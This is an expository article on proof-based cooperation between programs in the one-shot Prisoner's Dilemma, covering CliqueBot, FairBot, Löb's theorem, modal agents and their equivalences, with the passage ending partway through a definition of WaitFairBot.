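# Cooperation by proof between programs with different code and different axioms

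## Programs that read each other's code and search for proofs

Cooperation by proof lets two computer programs cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma that they play only once. Each program receives the other's source code before it moves, searches for a mathematical proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) developed the idea with tools from mathematical logic. The approach is attractive because the programs need not be copies of each other. They may differ in wording, programming language, and even the axioms from which they reason. How much they can differ before cooperation breaks down is mostly a question about logic. A separate question, about safety, is what stops a program that relies on proofs from cooperating with an opponent that defects.

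### The game and its program version

In the Prisoner's Dilemma two players each choose to cooperate (C) or to defect (D), and neither sees the other's choice first. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses these payoffs, with the row player's number first:

| | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
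| **Row plays D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who defects gains one unit and reduces the opponent's payoff by two, whatever the opponent does. If the players meet only once, and the payoffs already include everything they care about (reputation, for instance), then mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing alone. Each player then gets 1, but would have gotten 2 if both had cooperated.

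In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), each player submits a program instead of choosing a move directly. A computer runs the programs, and their outputs are the moves. Tennenholtz started from John von Neumann's observation in the 1940s that a program is both a set of instructions and a file, which other programs (or the program itself) can read. A program's move can therefore depend on the opponent's code. A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs, meaning a pair of programs such that neither player could get a higher expected payoff by submitting a different program while the other player's stays fixed.

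Tennenholtz proved that mutual cooperation is possible in such an equilibrium, using a program that cooperates only if the opponent's text is identical to its own. Later authors call this design CliqueBot. A player who submits any other program against it meets defection and gets at most 1 instead of 2. A more general theorem in the same paper shows that a payoff pair occurs in some program equilibrium if some pair of strategies produces it and it gives each player at least what that player can secure against a hostile opponent, which is 1 in the table above. Mutual defection also meets these conditions, so reading source code makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

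The two simplest programs, *CooperateBot* and *DefectBot*, ignore their opponent's code and always return C and D respectively. CliqueBot reads the code but only compares the text, although a player needs to know how the opponent will act. The obvious way to find out is to run the opponent's program. Suppose that program X runs Y on X's own code and copies the result, and that Y does the same with X. Then X runs Y, which runs X, and so on, and no call ever returns. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer study programs that do run their opponents, and point out that these programs have the advantage of responding identically to any two opponents that act alike. But such programs need a rule that ends the regress.

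We can sometimes prove what a program will do without running it. For example, CooperateBot returns C against every opponent, even one that would take a billion years to finish, because its code never calls the opponent. The rest of the formalism makes "there is a proof that the opponent cooperates" precise enough for a program to act on.

### Theories, and how arithmetic expresses facts about proofs

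A *theory* is a set of axioms together with rules of proof, such that a computer can check whether a given text is a proof. The two that matter most here are *Peano arithmetic* (PA), the standard theory of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and *ZFC*, the standard theory of sets. PA has a handful of axioms for zero, "the next number", addition and multiplication, plus the principle of induction, by which every number has a property if 0 has it and n + 1 has it whenever n does. Induction supplies one axiom for each property that the language can express, so PA has infinitely many axioms, but a computer can still recognise each of them. Mathematicians can define numbers as certain sets, and under that translation every theorem of PA becomes a theorem of ZFC. ZFC also proves much more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* describes it as more than sufficient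 for all ordinary mathematics.

The variables of PA range over numbers, so it is not obvious how PA could prove anything about programs or proofs. Kurt Gödel's device was to code them as numbers. Give each symbol a number, then use a little number theory to pack a sequence of numbers into a single one. Each formula φ now has a code, written ⌜φ⌝, and so does each proof, since a proof is a sequence of formulas. Checking a proof becomes a mechanical calculation with numbers, and arithmetic can express any such calculation. For a theory T there is accordingly a formula Proof_T(p, x) that holds exactly when p codes a T-proof of the formula with code x. The sentence

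□_T φ

abbreviates "there is a number p such that Proof_T(p, ⌜φ⌝)", in other words, a proof of φ in T exists. A plain □ stands for □_PA. For example, □(2 + 2 = 4) is true, since PA has a short proof of that equation.

Source code is text, so a program has a code number too. In *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues treat each player as an arithmetical formula with one blank, which is filled with the opponent's number. The player cooperates if the completed formula is true. This loses no generality, because arithmetic can represent any program. "X cooperates with Y", written X(Y) = C, is then a sentence that PA might prove. For simplicity, they also let a player ask an oracle (an imaginary device that always answers correctly) whether a proof exists. A real program would have to search for the proof, and an unlimited search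 would never end if there were none, so practical versions stop at a fixed length of proof.

A program that looks for a proof that the opponent cooperates *with it* has to refer to its own source code, but it can't contain a complete copy of itself plus anything more, because it would then be longer than itself. Programmers avoid this problem by *quining*, which stores a description once and uses it twice. The programmer writes a template with a blank and the instructions "take the text in the blank, put a quoted copy of that text into the text's own blank, and call the result S", then fills the blank with a quoted copy of the template. When the program runs, S is the text of the whole program, and later instructions can use S in any way. Kleene's recursion theorem, a basic result on computable functions, guarantees that this always works.

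The counterpart in arithmetic is the *diagonal lemma*. For every formula F(x) there is a sentence ψ such that PA proves

ψ ↔ F(⌜ψ⌝).

Critch's proof uses the same method. Let e be the function that takes the code of a formula θ(x) to the code of θ(⌜θ⌝), the sentence formed by putting θ's code into θ's blank. This function is computable, so arithmetic can express it. Let β(x) be the formula F(e(x)), and let ψ be β(⌜β⌝). Then ψ amounts to F(e(⌜β⌝)), and e(⌜β⌝) is by definition the code of β(⌜β⌝), which is ψ. The argument still works if the formulas have further blanks, and the programs here need one for the opponent. The lemma establishes only that ψ and F(⌜ψ⌝) are provably equivalent in truth value, not that they have the same meaning, so it is weaker than the common description of ψ as a sentence about itself.

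### Consistency, soundness and Σ1 sentences

A theory is *consistent* if it proves no contradiction. PA with the extra axiom 0 = 1 is inconsistent, and like every inconsistent theory, it proves every sentence. The arithmetic sentence Con(T) expresses the consistency of T. It is defined as ¬□_T(0 = 1), which means that no number codes a T-proof of 0 = 1. Logicians often write ⊥ for a fixed contradiction such as 0 = 1, so Con(T) becomes ¬□_T ⊥.

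A theory is *sound* if all its theorems about numbers are true. A sound theory is consistent, since a contradiction is never true, but a consistent theory can still prove falsehoods. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent theory T that contains a modest amount of arithmetic does not prove Con(T). Assume that PA is consistent, and add the false axiom ¬Con(PA). If the enlarged theory were inconsistent, PA would refute the new axiom and so prove Con(PA), which the theorem rules out. So PA + ¬Con(PA) is consistent but proves a falsehood.

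That false theorem is a *Σ1 sentence*, meaning that it asserts that some search succeeds in finding numbers that pass a test which a computer can finish. "Some even number greater than 2 is not the sum of two primes" is a Σ1 sentence, and so is "this program halts and outputs C". Every sentence □_T φ is also Σ1, because it asserts that a search for a T-proof of φ succeeds. A theory is *Σ1-sound* if it proves no false Σ1 sentence. PA + ¬Con(PA) is not Σ1-sound, because it proves ¬Con(PA), which falsely asserts that a search for a PA-proof of 0 = 1 succeeds.

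PA proves every *true* Σ1 sentence. Tanaka (2024) gives a short argument for this in *Logic and Computation*. If the search succeeds, there are particular numbers that pass the test. A theory with basic arithmetic can prove this by carrying out the test on them, and it follows that some numbers pass. A fragment of arithmetic much weaker than PA is enough, and whatever a theory proves, its extensions prove too, so PA, ZFC and even the unsound PA + ¬Con(PA) all prove every true Σ1 sentence. If a proof exists in any of these theories, PA can prove that it exists.

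There is no such guarantee for searches that fail. For example, PA proves DB(X) = D for every opponent X, where DB is DefectBot, but it does not prove that it has no proof of DB(X) = C. Since PA proves DB(X) = D, a proof of DB(X) = C would make it inconsistent. To rule out such a proof, PA would have to prove its own consistency. Barasz and colleagues therefore use a sequence of theories. PA+1 is PA with the axiom Con(PA), PA+2 is PA+1 with the axiom Con(PA+1), and so on. PA+1 proves that PA has no proof of DB(X) = C.

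### Löb's theorem

What can a theory prove about its own proofs? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* lists three *derivability conditions*, which the logician Martin Löb isolated in the 1950s. For PA, or any theory T that extends it, with □ here for □_T:

1. If T proves φ, then T proves that φ is provable. In symbols: if T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ. (The sign ⊢ abbreviates "proves".)
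2. T proves that its theorems obey modus ponens, the rule that leads from φ and "if φ then ψ" to ψ. In symbols: T ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
3. T proves that whatever is provable is provably provable. In symbols: T ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

The first condition follows from the fact about true Σ1 sentences, since □φ is a true Σ1 sentence whenever a proof of φ exists. The third comes from carrying out that reasoning inside T. All three are conditions on the formula that stands for "provable", and some other formulas that pick out exactly the same theorems violate them.

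The three conditions leave out something that looks harmless, namely □φ → φ, "if φ is provable, then φ". For someone who takes T to be sound, every sentence of this form is true. T itself can prove hardly any of the interesting ones. *Löb's theorem* states that

if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

So the only cases of "if φ is provable, then φ" that T can prove are those in which it proves φ anyway.

Critch illustrates how odd this is with the Riemann Hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The statement "if PA proves the Riemann Hypothesis, then the hypothesis is true" seems to express only ordinary confidence in proofs, yet it is as hard to prove in PA as the hypothesis itself. If PA proved the statement, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove the hypothesis, and PA would be unsound if the hypothesis were false.

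The proof is short, and it uses the diagonal lemma and every one of the derivability conditions. Assume T ⊢ □φ → φ. The diagonal lemma yields a sentence ψ such that T ⊢ ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ). Then:

- T ⊢ □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)), by condition 1 applied to one half of that equivalence.
- T ⊢ □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), by condition 2, used twice.
- T ⊢ □ψ → □φ, because condition 3 supplies □□ψ from □ψ.
- T ⊢ □ψ → φ, by the assumption.
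- T ⊢ ψ, because □ψ → φ is the other side of the equivalence.
- T ⊢ □ψ, by condition 1 again, and so T ⊢ φ.

The proof uses the assumption only once, at the fourth step, and never uses soundness. Löb's theorem therefore holds for unsound theories such as PA + ¬Con(PA) as well as for PA. Gödel's second theorem is the special case in which φ is a contradiction, ⊥. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is another way to write Con(T), so a theory that proved its own consistency would prove ⊥.

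### FairBot

The central program in what follows is *FairBot*, which Barasz and colleagues define in a single line: given the source code of an opponent X, return C if PA proves X(FairBot) = C, and otherwise return D. Quining supplies the reference to FairBot's own code. With FB for FairBot, the definition amounts to

FB(X) = C ↔ □[X(FB) = C].

*FairBot over T* is the same program with □_T in place of □, so there is a FairBot over ZFC, another over PA+1, and so on. Some later papers call the design DUPOC.

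PA has a very short proof that CooperateBot cooperates with FairBot, so FairBot cooperates and both players get 2. PA also proves that DefectBot defects. If PA is consistent, it cannot also prove that DefectBot cooperates, so FairBot defects and both players get 1. More generally, if PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. Barasz and colleagues call a program with this property *unexploitable*.

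FairBot against FairBot is harder, because mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent with the definition, and inspecting the code does not favour either. If both programs cooperate, each must have found a proof that the other cooperates. If both defect, no such proof exists, and each program correctly fails to find one.

Two FairBots that search through every proof up to some enormous length both return C when they play each other, but Critch sets out an argument that they will defect. Each returns C only if it finds a proof that the other will return C, so according to the argument neither can go first, and both searches run to their limit and fail. This is the regress of mutual simulation with a time limit added. The weak point is the assumption that one program must go first. In a simulation, one program has to finish before the other can continue, but a proof about two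 programs need not follow the order in which they run. Critch reports having seen dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists confront the question without a hint, and all of them, including Critch, got the answer wrong at first.

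## Two copy-checking programs that differ by one comment

The puzzle about two FairBots doesn't arise for CliqueBot, because it only compares its own text with its opponent's and never has to work out what the opponent will do. In the pseudocode below, `my_source` is the program's own text, which it gets by quining or from the computer that runs the game.

```
def CliqueBot(opponent):
    if opponent == my_source:
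        return C
    return D
```

Suppose that a second programmer copies this file and adds a comment, a note for human readers that the computer skips.

```
def CliqueBot(opponent):
    # cooperate only with exact copies
    if opponent == my_source:
        return C
    return D
```

When the first file, A, plays the second, B, A compares B's text with its own. The first lines match but the second lines differ, so A returns D. B makes the same comparison and also returns D. Each player gets 1, but each would have gotten 2 if both had submitted the same file.

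Unlike most comments, this one affects what the program does, because the test in the third line of B refers to the whole file, including the comment. A returns C when its input is A and D when its input is B, and B does the reverse.

| | Column submits A | Column submits B |
|---|---|---|
| **Row submits A** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Row submits B** | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Two programmers who choose between these files have no conflict of interest. A against B is not a program equilibrium, since either player would gain by switching to the other's file. But a player has to know the other's file to switch to it, and if both switch at once, their files will still differ. In a large population that is paired at random, with k equally common versions of CliqueBot, the average payoff is 1 + 1/k, which is 1.5 for two versions and 1.1 for ten.

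Two CliqueBots written in different programming languages also fail to recognize each other, because their code usually differs within the first few characters. The arithmetical version of CliqueBot, a formula that is true only of its own code number, has a similar problem. Suppose one programmer uses the Gödel numbering g and writes the formula G, which is true only of g(G). Another uses the numbering h and writes H, which is true only of h(H). Each formula has its own numbering built in, so G and H are different formulas. A numbering never gives two formulas the same code, so g(H) differs from g(G), and G defects. H defects for the same reason, as Barasz and colleagues point out. This sensitivity to wording also means that CliqueBot is not one of the "modal agents", whose moves depend only on what certain theories prove about the opponent.

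### Three inventions of the same program

*Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Howard, 1988) starts from an argument by Anatol Rapoport. Rapoport argued in 1966 that a fully rational player knows the opponent is equally rational and faces the same choice, so the two will decide alike, and both do better if they cooperate. Howard replaced the players with programs so that he could examine this argument without getting into free will or backwards causation. He imagined a tournament in which each program receives its opponent's code as data, so it can tell what type of opponent it faces but not which individual. The idea came from the game theorist K. G. Binmore, who had suggested studying players with their Gödel numbers written on their foreheads.

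Howard called his version of CliqueBot MIRROR. He compared it with unconditional defection in a tournament with five copies of each, where every player meets the nine others once. A MIRROR player gets 2 from each of the four other MIRROR players and 1 from each of the five defectors, for a total of 13. A defector gets 1 from everyone, for a total of 9.

Howard showed that a program can recognise its own text by writing one that does so in 37 lines of BASIC. Eighteen lines perform the check, another eighteen store a copy of those lines as data, and the last marks the end. Using a technique called quining, the program reads its opponent line by line, checking the first half against the stored lines and the second half against the same lines with the word DATA in front. Shortly before the article went to print, Howard learned that R. Preston McAfee had independently established the result and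 applied it to the Prisoner's Dilemma in an unpublished 1984 article, "Effective Computability in Economic Decisions".

Tennenholtz simplified the self-reference in 2004. In his programming language, P1 and P2 stand for the two players' files, so the whole test is "IF P1 = P2", and no program has to store a copy of itself. Barasz and colleagues named this design CliqueBot, and it is also called IsMeBot and "Cooperate with Copies".

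Howard already knew that the design was fragile. Anyone can insert extra spaces in one line of his program and change the matching DATA line, and the result is a new type that cooperates only with its own copies. If a programmer changes the working line but not the copy stored in the DATA line, the edited program still tests for Howard's original text. It therefore cooperates with the original program, which defects because the texts don't match, so the edited program gets 0 and the original gets 3. Adding a comment to only one half of a quined CliqueBot has the same effect.

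### What exact comparison achieves

If the self-description is correct, CliqueBot's safety can be proved in two lines. CliqueBot returns C only if the opponent's text is identical to its own. Identical texts run on identical inputs give identical outputs, so the opponent also returns C. This argument assumes that the computer runs both files in the same way, but it doesn't rely on any mathematical theory. FairBot's safety does rely on one, so *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) assumes throughout that its programs' proof system is sound.

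CliqueBot also needs little computation. Comparing two files takes at most about as many steps as the shorter file has characters, whereas the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with proof length. The comparison works even if nobody can understand the code. Cooper and colleagues warn that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. But two copies of such a network are easy to compare, number by number.

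The greatest strength of textual comparison is how many outcomes it can support. Tennenholtz's theorem about payoff pairs is the two-player case of a *folk theorem*, the usual name in game theory for a theorem that nearly every reasonable outcome is an equilibrium. The full version covers any number of players. Let u_i be player i's payoff, s_i a possibly random strategy for player i, and s_−i a combination of strategies for everyone else, who randomise independently. The lowest payoff to which the others can hold player i, if i makes the best possible reply, is

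v_i = min over s_−i of (max over s_i of u_i(s_i, s_−i)).

A list of payoffs is *feasible* if some combination of independent strategies produces it on average, and *individually rational* if every player i gets at least v_i. According to the theorem, a list of payoffs is the result of some program equilibrium exactly when it is feasible and individually rational. (To avoid trouble with programs that never halt, Tennenholtz uses a language without loops.)

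To support a given list of payoffs, every player submits the same program. It contains each player's agreed strategy and, for each player i, the strategies with which the others can hold i down to v_i. The program checks the other players' files in order and, at the first player i whose file differs from its own, plays its part in holding i down. If all the files match, it follows the agreed strategy. If only player i submits a different program, i gets at most v_i and so gains nothing.

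A three-player game from Cooper and colleagues illustrates the mechanism. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives 3 to everyone, or defect, which gives 8 to the defector alone. Player 1 can do nothing or move 3 units between players 2 and 3 in either direction. If players 2 and 3 cooperate and player 1 does nothing, each player gets 6. Player 2 could get 11 by defecting, and would still have 8 if player 1 then took 3 units away. Defecting leaves player 2 worse off, with 5, only if player 1 takes the 3 units and player 3 also defects.

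So players 1 and 3 must act together, and player 1 has to know which of the other two deviated. A program that picks one opponent at random and simulates it may find player 2 defecting, but player 2 may only be responding to a defection by player 3. Textual comparison identifies the deviator as the player whose file is different. Cooper and colleagues prove that programs that rely on simulation cannot reach all the payoffs in Tennenholtz's theorem unless they share a source of random numbers. Nobody appears to have proved a theorem of this scope for programs that search for proofs in general n-player games.

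The same mechanism makes a stray comment more harmful. Suppose all three players submit Tennenholtz's program for this game, but player 2's file has one added comment. Player 1's program finds that file 2 is different and takes 3 units from player 2, while player 3's program finds the same difference and defects. Player 2's program checks file 1 first, finds that it differs from its own, and defects to hold down player 1's payoff. The players receive 0, 5 and 11 respectively instead of 6 each, so player 1 loses the most even though its file had no added comment.

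### Repairs

These equilibria exist only if the players' programs have the same text. Cooper and colleagues note that if someone, perhaps in a different community, writes a slightly different CliqueBot, the two versions defect on each other. Barasz and colleagues compare a world of such programs to an all-out war between incompatible cliques. Howard describes the remaining problem as how to cooperate with a wider range of opponents without being exploited by those that do not reciprocate.

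The simplest remedy is for everyone to agree on one standard text. If all players submit the same published file, down to the last space, their CliqueBots cooperate. But the players then have to do all of their coordination before the game. They need a common language, a common file and a reason to expect that the others will use it. If two communities publish different standards, their programs defect against each other, as A and B do in the table.

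A programmer might instead give CliqueBot a list of accepted programs. Suppose A's author writes a new version, A2, which cooperates with copies of itself and with B. When A2 plays B, it finds B on its list and returns C. B compares A2's text with its own and returns D, so A2 gets 0. Barasz and colleagues therefore warn that the list should contain only programs that would cooperate back. B's author could make B accept A2 too, but this changes B's text, so A2's list is then out of date. The two authors can avoid this problem by writing their programs together. Howard notes that a small change to his algorithm yields programs P and Q that each recognise the other but not itself. A list can therefore allow cooperation between programs with known differences, even programs in different languages, but people have to choose the members in advance, and a third version with a new comment would not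 be on the list.

One-sided listing is safe if the listed program responds to what its opponent does instead of how its opponent is written. Howard's example is a strategy he calls TAT-FOR-TAT, in which a program on a fast computer always has time to calculate a slower opponent's move and then makes the same move. A slow program can store the fast program's listing and cooperate whenever it meets that listing, because the fast program will then cooperate too. If all the slow programs do this, the fast program gets cooperation from every opponent, while slow programs of different types still defect against each other.

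The most direct way to handle a stray comment is to strip comments before comparing. Each program deletes the comments from both files and cooperates if the remaining text matches, so A and B, rewritten this way, cooperate. Further steps could remove differences in spacing or variable names. However, the safety argument now also requires that two files with the same stripped text always act alike. A careless stripping routine can make this false, such as a CliqueBot routine that deletes everything on a line from the first `#` onwards.

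```
def CliqueBot(opponent):
    mark = "#"
    if strip(opponent, mark) == strip(my_source, mark):
        return C
    return D
```

An opponent can submit the same file with the second line changed to `mark = "#"; return D`. The `#` is inside quotation marks, so it does not start a comment, and the opponent always defects. The stripping routine still cuts both versions of the line after the first quotation mark, so the stripped texts match, and CliqueBot cooperates and gets 0. A correct routine has to follow the grammar of the programming language.

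Howard suggested a looser comparison, in which a program finds the subroutine that its opponent uses for the Prisoner's Dilemma and cooperates if that subroutine is identical to its own. The rest of the two programs could then differ completely. The program must find the subroutine that determines the opponent's move, because an opponent could include a matching subroutine and never use it. Howard mentions a parallel in biology, the "green-beard effect", in which a gene gives its carriers a visible label and makes them altruistic towards others with the label. Mutants that have the label without the altruism can exploit the rest. This cannot happen in Howard's design, because the label is the subroutine that determines the move.

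Stripping and shared subroutines reduce the amount of text that has to match, but the programmers still have to agree beforehand on which differences their comparison will ignore. If one programmer's routine deletes comments and another's also deletes blank lines, the routines themselves differ, and the programs defect. No routine can cover every case, because no algorithm can decide whether two arbitrary programs always act alike. A routine that never matches programs that act differently will therefore fail to match some that act identically.

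## Two proof-searching programs written differently, both using Peano arithmetic

Two FairBots still cooperate if one has an added comment, or if one is written in Python and the other in Lisp. FairBot needs no rule about which differences in wording to ignore, because it searches only for a proof that the opponent will cooperate. When both programs search for proofs in Peano arithmetic, Löb's theorem guarantees that the proofs exist.

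### The argument line by line

Let FB₁ and FB₂ be FairBots over PA with different source code. Write a for the sentence FB₁(FB₂) = C and b for FB₂(FB₁) = C. The first program cooperates if PA proves b, and the second cooperates if PA proves a. Barasz and colleagues prove that both cooperate in five lines, where ∧ means "and":

1. PA ⊢ □b → a, and PA ⊢ □a → b.
2. PA ⊢ (□a ∧ □b) → (a ∧ b).
3. PA ⊢ □(a ∧ b) → (□a ∧ □b).
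4. PA ⊢ □(a ∧ b) → (a ∧ b).
5. PA ⊢ a ∧ b.

Line 1 comes from the two source codes. FB₁ returns C if a proof of b exists, and PA can prove this by following the code. The same goes for FB₂ and a. Line 2 combines the two halves of line 1. Line 3 means that a proof of a ∧ b can be extended by a step to a proof of a, or to a proof of b. It follows from the first two derivability conditions. Line 4 follows from lines 3 and 2 and has the form that Löb's theorem requires, with a ∧ b in place of φ. Line 5 is the conclusion of Löb's theorem.

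Since PA proves a ∧ b, it proves b, so FB₁ finds a proof of b and returns C. PA also proves a, so FB₂ returns C.

If the two programs were identical, a and b would be the same sentence, line 1 would read □a → a, and Löb's theorem would apply directly. Barasz and colleagues give that shorter proof first, but they regard the identity of the two programs as an accident that hides how the cooperation works. The longer proof doesn't assume that the programs are identical and uses only the facts about them in line 1.

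Line 1 still holds under many differences between the programs. They can try candidate proofs in different orders, since a search through all of them will find a proof of b if one exists, whatever the order. They can also use different Gödel numberings, a difference that was enough to make two CliqueBots defect. PA can prove that a proof under one numbering translates into a proof under the other, so the two formulas for "provable" are provably equivalent.

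One program might also try some shortcuts first and search exhaustively only if they fail. The opponent then only has to prove that the program either returns C or goes on to the exhaustive search, not that the shortcuts are any good. A comment makes this point under *AI cooperation in practice* (Slepnev, 2010), the forum post in which Slepnev first sketched this kind of cooperation.

This example also shows that cooperation depends on the "if" in FairBot's definition, while safety depends on the "only if". Suppose the shortcuts sometimes accept a faulty proof. Line 1 still holds, because the program still returns C whenever a real proof exists, so it still cooperates with other FairBots. But it may now also return C when no proof exists, which an opponent could exploit. Safety also depends on the truth of what PA proves, which the five lines never assume. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey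 for mathematicians, assumes only that what PA proves about the outputs of the programs in question is true.

The proof also settles the puzzle that misled Critch's colleagues. Neither search has to wait for the other, because each goes through a fixed list of texts that includes the proof above, written out in full.

### Modal agents

Barasz and colleagues generalise the argument to a whole class of programs. They use *GL*, a logic named after Gödel and Löb, whose symbol □ obeys the laws of provability in PA. GL is a modal logic, one of a family of logics that deal with notions such as "necessarily", so they call the programs *modal agents*.

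A program X is a modal agent if it has a formula φ such that, for every opponent Z, PA proves

[X(Z) = C] ↔ φ([Z(X) = C], [Z(Y₁) = C], …, [Z(Yₙ) = C]).

Here Y₁ to Yₙ are simpler modal agents, fixed in advance, and every variable in φ must appear inside a □. So X's move depends only on what PA can prove about how Z treats X and how Z treats Y₁ to Yₙ. An agent of *rank 0* has no Y₁ to Yₙ, so its formula can refer only to how Z treats X. FairBot has rank 0, with the formula φ(p) = □p. CooperateBot, whose formula is a tautology, and DefectBot, whose formula is a contradiction, also have rank 0.

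The requirement that every variable stand inside a □ removes the ambiguity that troubles programs which simulate each other. If two programs simply copy each other's moves, then a ↔ b and b ↔ a, and these equations hold equally well if both cooperate or if both defect. For two FairBots the equations are a ↔ □b and b ↔ □a, which combine into

a ↔ □□a.

By a theorem of GL, an equation of this kind, with a on the right only inside boxes, has just one solution, in the sense that PA proves any two solutions equivalent. Every theorem of PA is a solution, because PA proves both sides. So a is equivalent to a theorem, and PA proves a. Mutual defection would be a solution only if PA proved ⊥ ↔ □□⊥, which amounts to proving that PA does not prove its own inconsistency. By Gödel's second theorem, PA cannot prove this if it is consistent.

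A computer can work out the moves of any two modal agents. One method, based on Saul Kripke's "possible worlds" models of modal logic, uses a table with a column for each program and rows for levels 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each level, □φ counts as true if φ is true at all lower levels. Level 0 has no lower levels, so every □φ is true there. Each row depends only on lower levels, so the circularity in the definitions causes no trouble. If PA is sound, the value a column settles on gives the program's actual move, with "true" meaning cooperation, and the programs that PA can prove cooperate are exactly those whose columns are true at every level. For two FairBots, both columns are true throughout. When FairBot plays DefectBot, its column is true at level 0 and false from level 1 on, so FairBot defects, but PA can prove neither that it cooperates nor that it defects.

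It follows that the moves of two modal agents against each other depend only on their formulas and the formulas of the simpler agents on their lists. All versions of FairBot over PA therefore get the same results against any given modal agent, including each other.

Barasz and colleagues call two programs *behaviourally equivalent* if PA proves, for every opponent, that the two make the same move against it. A related theorem is that a modal agent always treats behaviourally equivalent opponents the same way. To prove this, we replace one opponent with the other in the agent's formula and check that the formula's truth value cannot change.

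Two FairBots with different code are not equivalent in this strict sense. Suppose Z cooperates only with the exact text of FB₁. Then PA proves that Z cooperates with FB₁ and defects against FB₂, so FB₁ cooperates with Z and FB₂ defects. The two FairBots have the same formula, but each applies it to how the opponent treats that FairBot's own text.

*JustBot*, by contrast, is behaviourally equivalent to a particular FairBot. It cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with that FairBot, so both programs search for a proof of the same statement about each opponent. A modal agent cannot exploit JustBot, because it would have to treat JustBot and FairBot differently. But a program that cooperates only with that FairBot's exact source code does exploit JustBot. It defects against JustBot, while JustBot cooperates because PA proves that the program cooperates with FairBot.

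CliqueBot is not a modal agent, since it treats behaviourally equivalent programs differently. Suppose G is CliqueBot's arithmetical formula, and a second program, G′, has the formula "G, and 0 = 0". Both cooperate with G and defect against every other program, and PA can prove that they always agree, yet G cooperates with G and defects against G′. The two files from the earlier example, A and B, don't show this, because they behave differently.

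Computers have checked much of this theory. Two of the paper's authors wrote a program that confirmed its results about modal agents. Duclaux and colleagues report that A. M. Berns formalised the theory in 2026 in Lean 4, a language in which a small core program verifies every step of a proof. Berns's library, ModalAgents, covers searches of unlimited length, as in the original paper. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* (2026) describes another Lean formalisation, with nine programs whose searches have a length limit.

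### Different definitions of the same FairBot

Fair programs written independently may differ in the sentence they try to prove as well as in their wording. Slepnev's post starts from a strategy proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky: cooperate if and only if you expect that the opponent will cooperate if and only if you do. In Slepnev's version, program A returns 1 (cooperate) if it finds a proof that A and B return the same value, and otherwise returns 0. He offered only a tentative proof that two such programs cooperate, and admitted that he had been studying the subject for four days.

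James Payor later proposed two other conditions for cooperating. In *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb*, he describes the first, which requires the program to find a proof that if it cooperates, its opponent does too. The second requires a proof that if the program *provably* cooperates, its opponent cooperates. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* paraphrases the second condition as saying that the program cooperates if its own cooperation would lead the opponent to cooperate.

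Write P for "this program cooperates" and Q for "the opponent cooperates with it". The definitions are then:

| Design | Definition |
|---|---|
| FairBot | P ↔ □Q |
| Slepnev's program | P ↔ □(P ↔ Q) |
| Payor's first program | P ↔ □(P → Q) |
| Payor's second program | P ↔ □(□P → Q) |

*Is there only one FairBot?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, observes that Slepnev's definition and Payor's second definition are both equivalent to FairBot's. The method is to put □Q in place of P and check that the result is a theorem of GL. For Slepnev's program the result is

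□Q ↔ □(□Q ↔ Q).

If PA proves Q, then it also proves □Q, so it proves that □Q and Q are equivalent. Conversely, if PA proves this equivalence, then it proves □Q → Q, and by Löb's theorem it proves Q. PA can formalize this argument, so □Q solves Slepnev's equation. The equation has only one solution up to provable equivalence, so P is equivalent to □Q, which is FairBot's definition.

Payor's first program passes the same test. The substitution gives □Q ↔ □(□Q → Q), and the difficult direction is again Löb's theorem, stated inside PA. So all four designs have the same modal formula, although their searches may find proofs of different lengths.

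The equivalence also answers an objection that readers raised under Slepnev's post. If Slepnev's program defects against DefectBot, the two programs return the same value, which seems to be the condition for cooperating. But the program cooperates only if it can *prove* that the values are equal. Since DefectBot never cooperates, Q is false, and P becomes equivalent to □⊥. The sentence the program must prove is then equivalent to Con(PA), which is true but not provable in PA, so the program defects, as it should.

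The different definitions can lead to different proofs of cooperation. Suppose that Payor's first program plays an ordinary FairBot, and write A and B for "the first program cooperates" and "FairBot cooperates". Then A ↔ □(A → B) and □A → B. Since A is equivalent to a sentence that begins with □, the third derivability condition gives PA ⊢ A → □A, and FairBot's definition then gives PA ⊢ A → B. Payor's program searches for a proof of A → B, so A holds. PA can verify the proof of A → B and therefore proves A, so FairBot also cooperates.

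This proof does not need Löb's theorem, but it needs more information about one of the programs. The step from A to □A requires PA to prove that Payor's program cooperates *only if* the proof exists, and Payor calls this requirement a flaw. The program with careless shortcuts would break this step but not the five-line proof for two FairBots.

### A true condition that PA cannot prove

Suppose a programmer worries about relying on PA and adds a safety check to FairBot. The new program first checks whether PA proves 0 = 1, and if so, it defects. Otherwise it acts like FairBot. If PA is consistent, the check never makes the program defect, so it looks harmless.

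The resulting program, called *WaitFairBot₀*, is the simplest member of a family that Barasz and colleagues define. For each number K, writing W for WaitFairBot_K and □ᴷ for K boxes in a row, the definition is

[W(X) = C] ↔ (¬□ᴷ⁺¹⊥ ∧ □(¬□ᴷ⊥ → [X(W) = C])).

If K is 0, this reduces to

[W(X) = C] ↔ (Con(PA) ∧ □[X(W) = C]).

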